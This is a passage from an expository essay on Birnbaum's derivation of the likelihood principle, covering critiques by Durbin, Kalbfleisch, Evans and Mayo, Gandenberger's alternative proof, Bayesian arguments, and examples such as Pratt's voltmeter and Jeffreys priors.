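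The researcher could instead average over the coin, counting the extreme results of both experiments, which gives a p-value of 5.3% in either case. This treats the merged outcomes alike, as sufficiency requires, but it violates conditionality, because neither experiment would give 5.3% if the researcher performed it alone.

A Bayesian with a flat prior doesn't face this choice. The coin flip multiplies the likelihood by one half at every θ, so the posterior is the same in the mixture as in either experiment alone. Cox had already noticed in 1958 that methods based only on observed likelihood ratios avoid his two-instruments problem, because the ratios are the same with or without conditioning.

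### A version with a weaker premise

Birnbaum in 1972, and Basu in 1975, replaced sufficiency with something weaker. The University of Bath notes give this version, which uses a biased coin in place of the fair one. The coin selects E₁ with probability 1/(1+c) and E₂ with probability c/(1+c). In the running example these are 1/5 and 4/5, so the two outcomes have the same probability in the mixture:

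1/5 × 220 θ³(1−θ)⁹ = 4/5 × 55 θ³(1−θ)⁹ = 44 θ³(1−θ)⁹

The proof requires only that two outcomes of one experiment carry the same evidence if they are equally probable at every θ, so it doesn't need a merging statistic. Conditionality then extends this equivalence to the separate experiments, as before.

The notes derive the new premise from two simpler ones: that the evidence depends only on the statistical model and the outcome, and that it doesn't depend on how we label the outcomes. If two outcomes are equally probable at every θ, swapping their labels doesn't change the model, so they must provide the same evidence. A critic who accepts these two premises can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting sufficiency alone. But Gandenberger thinks the change doesn't answer any important objection to the proof, and the original premise is easier to grasp.

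### The converse

The likelihood principle also implies both of Birnbaum's premises. It implies sufficiency because a full record of the data and the value of a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihoods, as in the example of the two assistants, where one recorded the sequence and the other only the count.

The probability of an outcome in a mixture is the probability of selecting the experiment times the probability of the outcome in that experiment. The selection probability doesn't involve θ, so the two outcomes that conditionality treats as equivalent again have proportional likelihoods. In Cox's example, the coin halves the likelihood function for every reading without changing its shape.

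The likelihood principle is therefore equivalent to sufficiency and conditionality together. According to the University of Bath notes, anyone who uses methods that violate the likelihood principle has to explain which premise they reject. Giere makes the stronger claim that conditionality alone implies the likelihood principle. Evans gives such a proof, but it allows conditioning on any ancillary statistic, including those in experiments invented for the proof. This is more debatable than conditioning on the result of a coin toss that decided which instrument was used.

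*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) verifies a version of the equivalence in the proof-checking language Lean, for experiments with finitely many outcomes and finitely many values of θ. It treats Ev as a single function that assigns one result to each pair of experiment and outcome. The equalities in Birnbaum's chain then combine by transitivity, so a critic has to dispute either the premises or the assumption that such a function can represent evidence.

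## Whether the derivation succeeds

Birnbaum's proof joins three equalities:

Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E*, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂)

E* is the mixture in which a coin toss selects one of the two experiments. The outer equalities follow from conditionality, and the middle one follows from sufficiency. In the running example, the p-value is 7.3% for x₁ and 3.3% for x₂, so anyone who treats p-values as measures of evidence has to reject some step in the derivation. Some critics have proposed narrower premises. Others doubt that the equalities can be combined, or that the terms keep the same meaning throughout.

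### Narrower premises

Durbin would remove the outer equalities. Sufficiency implies that evidence depends on the data only through the minimal sufficient statistic, and he thought it reasonable to put the same limit on conditioning. Under his modified principle, a researcher can condition on the choice of experiment only if the minimal sufficient statistic shows which experiment it was.

In Cox's example, the good instrument gives a narrow likelihood function and the poor one a wide one, so the minimal sufficient statistic shows which instrument was used, and the researcher can still condition on it. But in Birnbaum's mixture, the minimal sufficient statistic for the merged outcome shows only that there were three successes in twelve trials, not which plan the researcher followed, so neither outer equality follows from Durbin's principle. Durbin wanted to show what would happen to Birnbaum's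 theorem if people found the restriction plausible. He did not argue for adopting it as a basic principle.

Under the restriction, researchers must analyze similar outcomes very differently. Suppose the coin selects the plan with twelve fixed trials and five succeed. No outcome of the other plan has a proportional likelihood, so the researcher can condition on the coin. With three successes the researcher can't, so a frequentist would have to average over both plans and report a p-value of 5.3% instead of 7.3%.

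The American Bayesian Leonard Savage objected in 1970 that experiments differing "only microscopically" could then lead to very different conclusions, as Gandenberger reports. Suppose the researcher who waits for the third success has a one-in-a-million chance of recording an extra failure. The two likelihoods are no longer exactly proportional, so conditioning is permitted again and the p-value jumps back to 7.3%.

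John Kalbfleisch's *Sufficiency and Conditionality* (1975) proposed a restriction that removes the middle equality instead. He distinguished experimental ancillaries, which come from actual randomisation such as a coin toss, from mathematical ancillaries, which exist only because of the probabilities in the model. According to Gandenberger, Kalbfleisch applied sufficiency only to experiments that are not mixtures. A researcher would therefore condition on the coin first and then use sufficiency within the experiment performed. The outcomes (1, x₁) and (2, x₂) come from different experiments, so sufficiency can no longer equate them.

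A weaker ban, covering only mixtures of two equally probable experiments, would not block Birnbaum's derivation, because he could add a third experiment or use a biased coin.

Kalbfleisch's rule keeps the natural answer to Cox's example, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a researcher tosses the coin, gets three successes in twelve trials, and loses the record of which plan the coin selected. As with the lost order of the successes, the researcher could replace the record at random, here by picking the plan with twelve fixed trials with probability 0.8, and the invented record would be as informative about θ as the real one. Yet the p-value would be 7.3% or 3.3%, depending on which plan was picked. A frequentist who follows Kalbfleisch has to hold that the plan affects the evidence about θ, even though we would learn nothing more about θ by finding out the plan.

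### Gandenberger's new proof

Gandenberger designed his proof to work even if one accepts restrictions like these. It keeps conditionality for experiments with actual randomisation and replaces sufficiency with what he calls the weak ancillary realisability principle.

Gandenberger illustrates the new premise with a spinner. It has four regions of unknown size, R₁, R₂, S₁ and S₂, but we know that R₁ and R₂ together cover half of it. We could spin it once. Or we could toss a fair coin, then spin a dial containing only R₁ and R₂ if the coin lands heads, or only S₁ and S₂ if it lands tails, with the regions in their original proportions. Each region has the same overall probability under both procedures. He claims that if the result is R₁, knowing which procedure produced it wouldn't help us estimate the sizes of the regions.

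In general, suppose that a set of outcomes of a one-stage experiment has the same known probability p whatever θ is. According to the premise, each outcome carries the same evidence as it would if a coin with bias p had first decided whether the result would come from that set. We can always run this two-stage version by tossing the coin and then repeating the original experiment until it gives an outcome from the selected set. The discarded results provide no information about θ, because we already knew how probable they were.

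To apply the proof to the running example, let f = 220θ³(1−θ)⁹, the probability of three successes in twelve fixed trials. Now imagine a one-stage experiment with these probabilities:

| | Left column | Middle columns | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ½f | ½(1−f), divided among the twelve other possible counts | 0 |
| Bottom row | ½(1−f) | 0 | ½f |

The top row and the left column each have a total probability of 1/2 for every θ. The proof uses both facts to interpret the top-left outcome.

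1. By realisability, the top-left outcome carries the same evidence as it would if a fair coin had selected the top row. By conditionality, we can ignore the coin. Within the top row, the probabilities are those of the experiment with twelve fixed trials, so the outcome is equivalent to three successes in that experiment.
2. The same reasoning applies to the left column, which contains only two outcomes. The top-left outcome is therefore also equivalent to "yes" in an experiment that gives "yes" with probability f and "no" with probability 1−f.
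3. It follows that three successes in twelve fixed trials carry the same evidence as this "yes".
4. For the researcher who waits for the third success, the proof uses another table, whose top row has probability 4/5 and whose left column has probability 1/5. The top-left outcome has probability 4/5 × 55θ³(1−θ)⁹ = 44θ³(1−θ)⁹. Within the top row this becomes 55θ³(1−θ)⁹, the probability that the third success comes on trial twelve. Within the left column it becomes 220θ³(1−θ)⁹, or f. The third success on trial twelve is therefore equivalent to the same "yes".

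So the two researchers have the same evidence. Gandenberger assumes that each experiment has finitely many possible outcomes. We can meet that assumption here by counting all waits of more than, say, a thousand trials as one outcome.

Kalbfleisch's restriction doesn't affect this proof, because the proof never uses sufficiency and applies realisability only to one-stage experiments. Durbin's restriction would rule out the simplified table above, because the bottom-right outcome has the same likelihood function as the top-left one. Gandenberger avoids this by splitting the bottom-right outcome into two with different likelihood functions.

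His way of splitting it subtracts the smallest value f can take, which doesn't work if that value is zero, as it is here when θ can be 0 or 1. But other splits work, such as giving one new outcome a share θ² of the probability and the other a share 1−θ².

With such a split, Durbin's own principle is enough to show that the two researchers have equivalent evidence. He stated it for any experiment mathematically equivalent to a mixture, and the table is equivalent to one whether we divide it by row or by column. Birnbaum seems to have suspected something like this. In a 1970 comment quoted in Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014), he wrote that Durbin's version was still "too strong" to be compatible with standard non-Bayesian methods. He later made the same objection to Kalbfleisch's version.

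Someone who wants p-values to measure evidence still has a reason to resist Gandenberger's realisability premise. If we treat "yes" as the result that counts against θ = 1/2, its p-value is 5.4%, which matches neither researcher's p-value. Each use of the premise seems reasonable alone, but the proof applies it to the same outcome in two ways. Gandenberger defends this with the example of a spinner that can be divided into regions of known probability in two overlapping ways. He argues that being able to divide it one way doesn't make it less reasonable to divide it the other way.

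### When two ancillary statistics compete

Evans thinks it matters a great deal how we divide an experiment. He treats each principle as a relation, meaning a set of pairs whose members the principle counts as equivalent. Each member is an experiment together with an outcome. For example, the likelihood relation contains every pair whose members have proportional likelihood functions for the same θ.

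A relation is transitive if, whenever it links a to b and b to c, it also links a to c. "Is the same height as" is transitive, but "has a common factor greater than 1 with" is not, because 2 shares such a factor with 6, and 6 with 3, but 2 and 3 share none. Evans uses this example to show what can go wrong when we force a relation to be transitive. Any two numbers x and y both share a factor with xy, so adding the missing links would connect every whole number from 2 upwards to every other, and the relation would carry no information.

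The likelihood and sufficiency relations are transitive. The conditionality relation, which for Evans allows conditioning on any ancillary statistic, is not. His example is an experiment with two rows, two columns and two possible values of θ:

| Outcome | Probability if θ = 1 | Probability if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 4/12 | 5/12 |
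| Row 2, column 2 | 4/12 | 3/12 |

Row 1 has probability 4/12 under both values of θ, and column 1 has probability 6/12 under both. The row and the column are therefore both ancillary. But we can't condition on both at once, because together they determine the whole outcome, whose distribution depends on θ.

Suppose the outcome is row 1, column 1. It is twice as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 2, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 1. A frequentist would also want to know how often this method of estimation gives the right answer, and that depends on which outcomes we include:

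| Outcomes included | Chance of a correct estimate if θ = 1 | Chance of a correct estimate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Row 1 only | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Column 1 only | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Conditionality links the outcome in the whole table to the same outcome in the row experiment and in the column experiment, but it doesn't link the row and column experiments directly. Evans doubts that a frequentist would consider those two equivalent, because the estimate's accuracy differs between them. Someone who looks only at likelihoods has no difficulty treating them as equivalent, because the ratio is 2 to 1 in all three experiments.

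Evans then shows that adding every link needed to make conditionality transitive gives exactly the likelihood relation. Starting from conditionality and sufficiency together gives the same relation, so sufficiency contributes nothing once the extra links are in place.

Without those links, the two premises cover less than the likelihood principle does. For example, suppose one researcher plans a single trial, another plans to continue until the first success, and both succeed on the first trial. Both results have probability θ, so they are equivalent under the likelihood principle. But sufficiency and conditionality can connect them only through a third experiment, such as Birnbaum's mixture.

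Evans concludes that Birnbaum left out a hypothesis. To derive the likelihood principle, one must accept sufficiency, conditionality and all the further equivalences that the two generate together. He sees no good reason for a frequentist to accept those further equivalences.

But Birnbaum's premises are claims that the evidence in two cases is *the same*, and sameness is transitive. If Ann is the same height as Ben and Ben is the same height as Carol, then Ann is the same height as Carol, and no further hypothesis is needed. Similarly, if the outcome in Evans's table carries the same evidence as the outcome in the row experiment and the outcome in the column experiment, then the row and column outcomes carry the same evidence as each other.

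Birnbaum's premise is that conditionality gives exactly equal evidence. A critic could say that the evidence is only approximately equal and that small differences could add up along a chain, but this rejects the premise. So Evans's example seems to be a reason for frequentists to reject unrestricted conditioning on ancillary statistics, not a gap in the proof. Evans also thinks the problem is conditionality, and he says the principle is almost certainly defective as currently stated.

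Durbin's restriction doesn't remove this problem. The four outcomes in the table all have different likelihood ratios, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the complete outcome, which includes both the row and the column. Limiting conditionality to actual coin tosses does remove the problem, because neither the row nor the column would count as one. Birnbaum's original proof needs conditionality only for the coin toss, so Evans's table isn't a counterexample to the conditioning used there.

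Evans (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, agrees that conditioning on an actual random choice is uncontroversial. He worries that this isn't enough, because in some problems a researcher seems to need to condition on an ancillary statistic that doesn't correspond to any physical randomisation. In Welch's example, that statistic is the gap between the two readings, which no coin toss determined.

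As a possible repair, Evans suggests conditioning only on what all the most detailed ancillary statistics have in common, which Basu called the laminal ancillary. In the two-by-two table, the row and the column have nothing in common, so the researcher would not condition and would report the accuracy for the whole table. Evans is unsure whether frequentists would like this solution. He is a Bayesian and thinks adding a prior solves the problem.

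### Whether conditionality is an instruction

Mayo thinks the proof fails even without new restrictions on its premises, because it uses the same expression in two different ways. She argues that proposing restrictions makes it easy for defenders to dismiss critics as people who want to deny the likelihood principle at any cost.

In her notation, every inference consists of a result and the experiment whose sampling distribution the researcher uses to interpret it. Suppose the mixture in the running example produces three successes in twelve trials. If the researcher interprets this result using the whole mixture, the p-value is the same, 5.3%, whichever plan the coin selected, as sufficiency requires.

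Mayo reads conditionality as an instruction to use the sampling distribution of the actual experiment, not the mixture's, once we know which experiment produced the result. The p-value is then 7.3% for one experiment and 3.3% for the other. To reach the likelihood principle, Birnbaum would have to equate the mixture's p-value of 5.3% with both.

She concludes that the proof is either unsound, because it requires us both to use the mixture and not to use it, or circular, because it assumes that the two ways of calculating always agree. Assuming that they always agree means assuming that the likelihood principle is never violated, which is what Birnbaum set out to prove.

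Dawid (2014) replies that Mayo's conditionality principle is not Birnbaum's. Birnbaum's premise is that two outcomes have the same evidential meaning. It doesn't specify which sampling distribution to use. Gandenberger likewise distinguishes Birnbaum's premises from their "operational" counterparts, which are instructions and so can conflict in a way that claims of equality can't. A Bayesian with a fixed prior satisfies both of Birnbaum's premises without choosing a sampling distribution. Víctor Peña and James Berger also defend the proof in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017).

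Birnbaum came to regret the form of this premise. Statisticians had used conditionality in only one direction, to replace a mixture with the experiment actually performed. His proof also requires the opposite direction, because it starts with an experiment performed alone and treats the outcome as though it had come from a mixture. In 1975 he blamed what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom" on this "unqualified equivalence formulation" of conditionality.

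A one-way rule would stop the proof at its first equality, but it is hard to defend as a claim about evidence. In Gandenberger's story, John and his colleague get the same reading from equally good thermometers, and only the colleague's thermometer was assigned by a coin toss. Having the same evidence is a symmetric relation, so a rule that equates the colleague's evidence with John's must apply in both directions.

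In her rejoinder, Mayo denies that she has changed the principle. She accepts that it states an equivalence, but says Dawid has overlooked the part of Birnbaum's definition that says to interpret the outcome "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment". On her reading, a result from the mixture is equivalent to the same result obtained without a coin toss only when it is interpreted using the experiment performed, not the whole mixture. She compares the proof to inferring p = r from p = q and q = r when q means different things in the two premises.

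But q in Birnbaum's chain is Ev(E*, (1, x₁)), and a frequentist has to give it a value. As before, choosing 7.3% violates sufficiency and choosing 5.3% violates conditionality, so the frequentist has not avoided the conclusion while accepting both premises.

Mayo's frequentist accepts sufficiency in the mixture only for someone who averages over the coin, and then refuses to average over it. This position is consistent and quite close to Kalbfleisch's, but someone who holds it does not accept sufficiency as Birnbaum stated it. Dawid and Gandenberger therefore seem right that the proof is valid. Mayo's argument is better understood as explaining why a frequentist who conditions on the coin should not accept Birnbaum's version of sufficiency.

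Mayo also objects to how the proof merges the two outcomes. In her version, when the researcher performs E₂ and gets x₂, the value of the sufficient statistic is x₁ from E₁, an experiment that nobody performed. Bjørnstad (2014), in another reply with that title, points out that the proof works with any label for the merged outcomes. In the running example, the statistic could be 3/12, the proportion of successes under either plan. He then overstates his case by saying that the proof concerns two experiments that have both been performed. As Mayo notes, the likelihood principle also applies when only one of the two outcomes has been observed.

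### A computer-checked version and one without numbers

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota used the proof checker Lean to verify Evans's main results and their own. In the finite setting they define, a chain of four conditionality steps can connect any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods. Each half of the chain uses an artificial experiment with two competing ancillary statistics, much like the table in Gandenberger's proof.

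They then consider statistical methods, which may produce estimates, p-values, intervals or anything else. If a method always gives the same output for outcomes linked by conditionality, it must also give the same output for all outcomes with proportional likelihoods. By contrast, a method can satisfy sufficiency and still violate the likelihood principle. They verify this with a p-value based on the likelihood ratio, in two experiments with two outcomes each:

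| | Probability if θ = θ₁ | Probability if θ = θ₂ | P-value for testing θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x, first experiment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Outcome u, second experiment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |

The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values differ by a factor of two. The p-value always satisfies sufficiency, so the premise it violates must be conditionality.

The running example doesn't quite fit this setting of finitely many outcomes and values of θ, because the third success could take any number of trials and θ could be any number between 0 and 1. But it fits if we group very long waits together and restrict θ to, say, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. It's hard to see why anyone would accept the likelihood principle for this version and reject it for the original.

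The definition of conditionality matters more. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota allow conditioning on any ancillary statistic, which lets them derive the likelihood principle without sufficiency. Evans, Fraser and Monette had also derived it from conditionality alone in 1986, but Mayo-Wilson notes in *A Qualitative Generalization of Birnbaum's Theorem* that they too relied on a considerably stronger principle than Birnbaum's. A frequentist can reject this stronger principle because of Evans's two-by-two table and still agree that the coin toss is irrelevant in Cox's example.

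Mayo-Wilson's own theorem shows that the argument doesn't depend on numerical probabilities. It uses only comparisons, such as "this outcome is at least as likely under one hypothesis as that outcome is under another". The likelihood principle can't be translated directly into these terms, because the constant c is a number. Mayo-Wilson therefore starts from the equivalent principle that two outcomes carry the same evidence if some mixture of their experiments would make them equally likely under every hypothesis. In the running example, this is the mixture with probabilities 1/5 and 4/5. Comparative versions of sufficiency and conditionality imply the comparative version of this principle, by essentially the same proof as Birnbaum's.

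Mayo-Wilson also replies to the complaint that Birnbaum's mixture is only imaginary. Anyone with a random number generator could select between the two experiments with the required probabilities. Mayo is right that nobody can guarantee the selected experiment will produce the outcome in question, but this is true of any experiment, and conditionality doesn't require such a guarantee.

Comparisons contain less information than probabilities, which complicates the theorem. Suppose we toss a coin eleven times and learn only whether heads or tails came up more often. If we toss it twenty-one times instead, every comparison between the two possible results comes out the same way as before, whatever the coin's bias, but the result is a better guide to which side the coin favours. Mayo-Wilson therefore has to distinguish an actual mixture of two experiments from an experiment that merely has the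 same ordering.

### What remains in dispute

If a single function Ev assigns a value to every combination of experiment and outcome and satisfies both of Birnbaum's premises, then it satisfies the likelihood principle. Neither Evans's example nor Mayo's objection shows otherwise. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota say the substantive question is whether such a function is the right way to represent conditionality. They mention an alternative, suggested by Sture Holm and Ole Barndorff-Nielsen, in which conditioning improves a statement of the evidence instead of leaving it the same. One could then prefer the conditional analysis to the unconditional one without having to treat them as equal.

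Mayo's notation suggests another alternative, that an outcome has evidential meaning only relative to the set of outcomes we compare it with. On this view, Evans's table contains no paradox. If θ = 2, the estimation method is right 3/4 of the time relative to the row and 5/6 of the time relative to the column, and both figures are correct.

But a scientist with one result usually has to report one figure, so they need a rule for choosing the comparison set. A rule that covers every case defines a single function again, and Birnbaum's theorem applies to it. If the rule always selects the experiment that was performed, the p-value can depend on a record of the coin toss that contains no further information about θ. If the rule averages over the coin toss, the significance of John's reading can depend on his old bet. No rule can avoid both consequences and still assign 7.3% to one researcher's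 result and 3.3% to the other's.

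## The Bayesian case and the irrelevance of unobserved outcomes

Birnbaum aimed his argument at statisticians who did not use prior probabilities. Someone who does use them can reach the likelihood principle in two lines. Let π(θ) be the prior, and suppose that two experiments have given proportional likelihoods, so that L₁(θ) = c × L₂(θ) for every θ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior after the first experiment is

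π(θ)L₁(θ) / ∫π(t)L₁(t)dt = π(θ)cL₂(θ) / ∫π(t)cL₂(t)dt

= π(θ)L₂(θ) / ∫π(t)L₂(t)dt

The constant c cancels, and the last expression is the posterior after the second experiment.

In the running example of three successes in twelve trials, suppose that θ is either 1/4 or 1/2. Someone who starts with even odds gives θ = 1/2 a probability of 17% after seeing the data. Someone who starts out 90% sure that θ = 1/2 ends up 65% sure. They disagree, but neither has a reason to change their answer on learning which plan the researcher followed.

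### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a prior over θ, which must be the same for both experiments. It also requires updating by conditioning, which means adopting the posterior as one's new opinion after seeing the data.

Frequentists reject the prior. Prosper's *Probability and Statistical Inference* notes that Fisher and Neyman disagreed sharply about much else, but both took probability to be a relative frequency. On this view, one can give the probability of rain on March 7th, because that date recurs every year, but not the probability of rain tomorrow. A coin's bias is a fixed number, so it doesn't have a probability distribution either. But people who reject priors can still accept the likelihood principle, as Edwards did.

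The main argument for having a prior and updating it by conditioning comes from decision theory. *The Bayesian Way* sets out five axioms about preferences between gambles. They require, for example, that preferences are transitive and that new information never reverses a preference between two certain prizes. They also assume a scale of standard events, such as draws from an urn with known proportions of red and black balls, so that every uncertain event can be matched to a draw that seems equally probable. People whose preferences satisfy all five axioms must have degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. They must also update those beliefs by conditioning and choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

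Few people know their beliefs precisely enough to say whether their probability that θ exceeds 1/2 is 0.31 or 0.32. Berger and Wolpert therefore recommend using a class of plausible priors and checking whether they all lead to the same conclusion. The derivation still holds, because the constant c cancels for each prior in the class and both researchers get the same set of posteriors.

Berger and Wolpert also describe a "frequentist Bayesian", who uses a prior to find a good procedure but reports the procedure's average accuracy over all possible data. This person doesn't use the posterior to measure accuracy, so their conclusions can still depend on the design. The assumption that both experiments have the same prior is controversial even among Bayesians, because some calculate the prior from the design.

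Even with all these assumptions, the derivation only shows that Bayesians should treat the two results alike. Berger and Wolpert find it tempting to argue that if the likelihood function contains everything a Bayesian needs from the data, whatever the prior, perhaps it also does when nobody knows the prior. But someone who thinks a prior for θ is meaningless has no reason to agree, which is why Birnbaum's proof was important.

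### Jeffreys's complaint about p-values

A second argument for the principle is that unobserved results seem irrelevant. In 1939 the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that a p-value can lead us to reject a true hypothesis "because it has failed to predict observable results that have not occurred", which he called "a remarkable procedure".

Berger and Wolpert illustrate the complaint with two hypotheses about an experiment that has five possible results:

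| Result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under hypothesis A | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Probability under hypothesis B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Suppose that higher results count as more extreme, and that the result is 2. Its probability is 4% under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either of them. But the p-value is 11% for A and 5% for B, so we would reject B at the 5% level and keep A even at the 10% level. The p-values differ only because they include the probabilities of 3 and 4, which did not occur. We reject B because these results were less probable under B than under A, even though this means that their absence was more probable under B.

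*Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, replies that counting more extreme results makes it harder to reject a hypothesis. In the table, the observed result has a probability below 5% under both hypotheses. Adding the probabilities of 3 and 4 raises the total for A to 11%, so A is not rejected.

Some protection of this kind is necessary, because the probability of a single result can be low even if the hypothesis is true. For example, a fair coin has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses, but nobody would take that result as evidence that the coin is biased. The two-sided p-value avoids this mistake because every result is at least as far from 500 as 500 itself, so the p-value is 1.

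But relative likelihood also avoids this mistake, without using any unobserved results. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, θ = 1/2 has a relative likelihood of 1. The table is still puzzling after the reply, because A is saved by having given more probability to results that did not occur.

A reader's comment under the post defends the test differently. Hypothesis B predicts a result of 0 or 1 with 95% probability. The result was 2, so B failed to predict something that did happen. This fairly describes a test with a fixed 5% threshold, but A passes the same test only because its larger probabilities for 3 and 4 raise its total probability of a result of 2 or more above 5%.

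Error Statistics concedes in a note that one might want rejection to be harder still, but treats this as a separate issue. Berger and Wolpert argue that it should be much harder when the hypothesis specifies an exact value of θ. They consider the average of several normally distributed measurements with a known variance. If the two-sided p-value is 5%, the relative likelihood of the tested value is 0.15, so the data are only about seven times as probable under even the best-fitting alternative as under the tested value. Averaged over the alternatives, with no more weight on distant values than on nearby ones, the data are at most 2.4 times as probable. At a p-value of 1%, these figures are 28 and 8.

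Berger and Wolpert attribute this gap to averaging over more extreme results, though they note that it may not arise in one-sided tests. A frequentist can correctly answer that a p-value was never meant to be a likelihood ratio, but someone who reads a p-value of 5% as odds of twenty to one against the hypothesis is badly mistaken.

### How well a method probes for error

The more fundamental frequentist reply is that we can't judge a result without knowing what else the method could have produced. Mayo argues that inferences must account for the error probabilities of the process that generated the data. She wants this to avoid being misled in the case at hand, as well as to keep errors rare in the long run. On her view, data support a claim well only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false, and this depends on what results the method would have given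 for other data.

If a medical test always comes back negative, a negative result is worthless as evidence. We know this only because we know how the test would have turned out for a patient with the disease, but the likelihood function already includes that information. A negative result has probability 1 whether or not the patient has the disease, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Berger and Wolpert argue that one has to consider the possible results to construct the model, and so the likelihood function, but that once the data are in, only the probabilities of the observed result matter. The disagreement is therefore about whether the probabilities of the other results, such as 3 and 4 in the table, have any further relevance.

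Those probabilities affect how often a test misleads people, so they matter a great deal to someone choosing a test. It is much less clear how they help us interpret a result of 2, which was equally probable under both hypotheses. Mayo's reply is more persuasive when a researcher could have kept collecting data until the result looked good.

### Pratt's voltmeter

The American statistician John Pratt made unobserved outcomes look even less relevant with a story he told in the discussion of Birnbaum's paper. Tokdar gives the details in *Notes 9. The Likelihood Principle*. An engineer uses a very accurate voltmeter to measure a random sample of electron tubes. The readings range from 75 to 99 volts and look normally distributed, with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistician calculates a confidence interval for the mean voltage of such tubes. In Berger and Wolpert's version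 there are 25 tubes, which would give a 95% interval from about 85.3 to 88.7.

The statistician later visits the laboratory and notices that the meter only goes up to 100 volts. The ordinary analysis assumes that the meter could have recorded any voltage, so the statistician must analyse the data again. The statistician is then relieved to learn that the engineer has a second meter for higher voltages and would have used it if necessary.

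The next day the engineer phones to say that the second meter was broken on the day of the experiment. He wouldn't have waited for a repair, so the statistician says a new analysis is necessary after all. The engineer is astounded and says the statistician will be asking about his oscilloscope next, since he got exactly the readings he would have got with a working second meter.

The statistician is being reasonable, given the aim of 95% coverage whatever the true mean is. If the mean were 100 volts, about half the tubes would exceed the first meter's limit, and the ordinary calculation could have the wrong coverage. The condition of the second meter therefore affects the procedure's coverage, even though nobody needed that meter.

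The 100-volt limit doesn't affect the likelihood function, because all the readings were below 100 and the limit doesn't change the probability density of such readings. The likelihood is therefore the same whether the second meter was working, broken or nonexistent. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence about the mean is also the same.

A frequentist could spare the engineer the new analysis by adopting a rule to report the ordinary interval if every reading is below 100, and otherwise to report that the mean could be anything. The reported interval contains the true mean whenever the ordinary interval from an unlimited meter would have, so the rule's coverage is at least 95%. But the rule gives a useless answer if even one tube reaches the limit. A statistician who wants useful intervals in those cases has to accept that some of them will miss the true mean, and then the overall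 coverage depends on the second meter again.

The meter's limit would matter under the likelihood principle if the engineer had thrown out every tube above 100 volts without recording it. The remaining readings would come from the distribution of voltages below 100. To get the likelihood, we would have to divide the density of each reading by the probability that a tube's voltage is below 100, and that probability depends on the mean. Berger and Wolpert compare this to a journal that publishes only significant results. Someone who follows the likelihood principle still has to ask how the data were selected.

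### Default priors that depend on the design

Jeffreys objected to the influence of unobserved results on p-values, but such results also influence the priors he recommended. Many Bayesians want a default prior for when they know little about θ or don't want their own opinions to affect the analysis. A flat prior for θ isn't flat on other scales, so it is less neutral than it seems. As Prosper points out, it implies a prior proportional to 1/α² for α = 1/θ. Jeffreys's rule avoids this problem by giving equivalent priors on every scale.

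The rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average. With s successes and f failures, the log-likelihood is s log θ + f log(1−θ) plus a constant, and its curvature is s/θ² + f/(1−θ)². The Fisher information is the average of this curvature over all the outcomes the experiment could produce, so it depends on the design:

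| | Twelve trials fixed | Sampling to third success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 12θ | 3 |
| Expected failures | 12(1−θ) | 3(1−θ)/θ |
| Fisher information | 12/(θ(1−θ)) | 3/(θ²(1−θ)) |
| Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | θ^(−1/2) (1−θ)^(−1/2) | θ^(−1) (1−θ)^(−1/2) |
| Posterior after three successes in twelve trials | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Posterior probability that θ is at least 1/2 | 3.9% | 2.5% |

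Beta(a, b) is the distribution with density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1). Under both designs, a flat prior gives a Beta(4, 10) posterior and a 4.6% probability that θ exceeds 1/2.

The third success takes 30 trials on average if θ is 0.1 but only 6 if θ is 0.5. Sampling until the third success therefore provides more information when θ is small, so Jeffreys's rule gives more prior weight to small values. The two posteriors differ by the equivalent of half a success, which matters less with more data. With 30 successes in 120 trials, the posterior means are 0.252 and 0.249.

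Objective Bayesians, who use default priors of this kind, generally accept the conflict with the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes a 2006 textbook in which Ghosh and colleagues concede that objective Bayesians "have to live with some violations of the likelihood and stopping rule principles". She also quotes James Berger, who argued in the same year that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, which has to include the goal of the analysis. If the goal is to let the prior influence the result as little as possible, it isn't surprising that the best prior depends on the experiment.

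Berger had been more apologetic in his earlier book. Berger and Wolpert maintain that the evidence is always in the likelihood function, but admit that people have limited time to work out their priors. Many users of statistics also need simple methods that perform well in repeated use.

In one of Berger and Wolpert's examples, fifteen observations come from a completely unknown continuous distribution. Whatever the distribution is, the interval from the fourth-smallest to the fourth-largest observation contains the median with probability 96.5%. A Bayesian might use this interval because a sensible prior over all possible distributions is so hard to construct. Berger and Wolpert consider such compromises "a forced stab in the dark" and not a reason to doubt the likelihood principle.

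Subjective Bayesians think a prior should represent someone's opinion about θ. A coin doesn't become more biased because the person tossing it plans to stop at the third head, so the plan shouldn't affect the prior. Savage wrote that two results with proportional likelihoods have "exactly the same thing to say" about the parameter.

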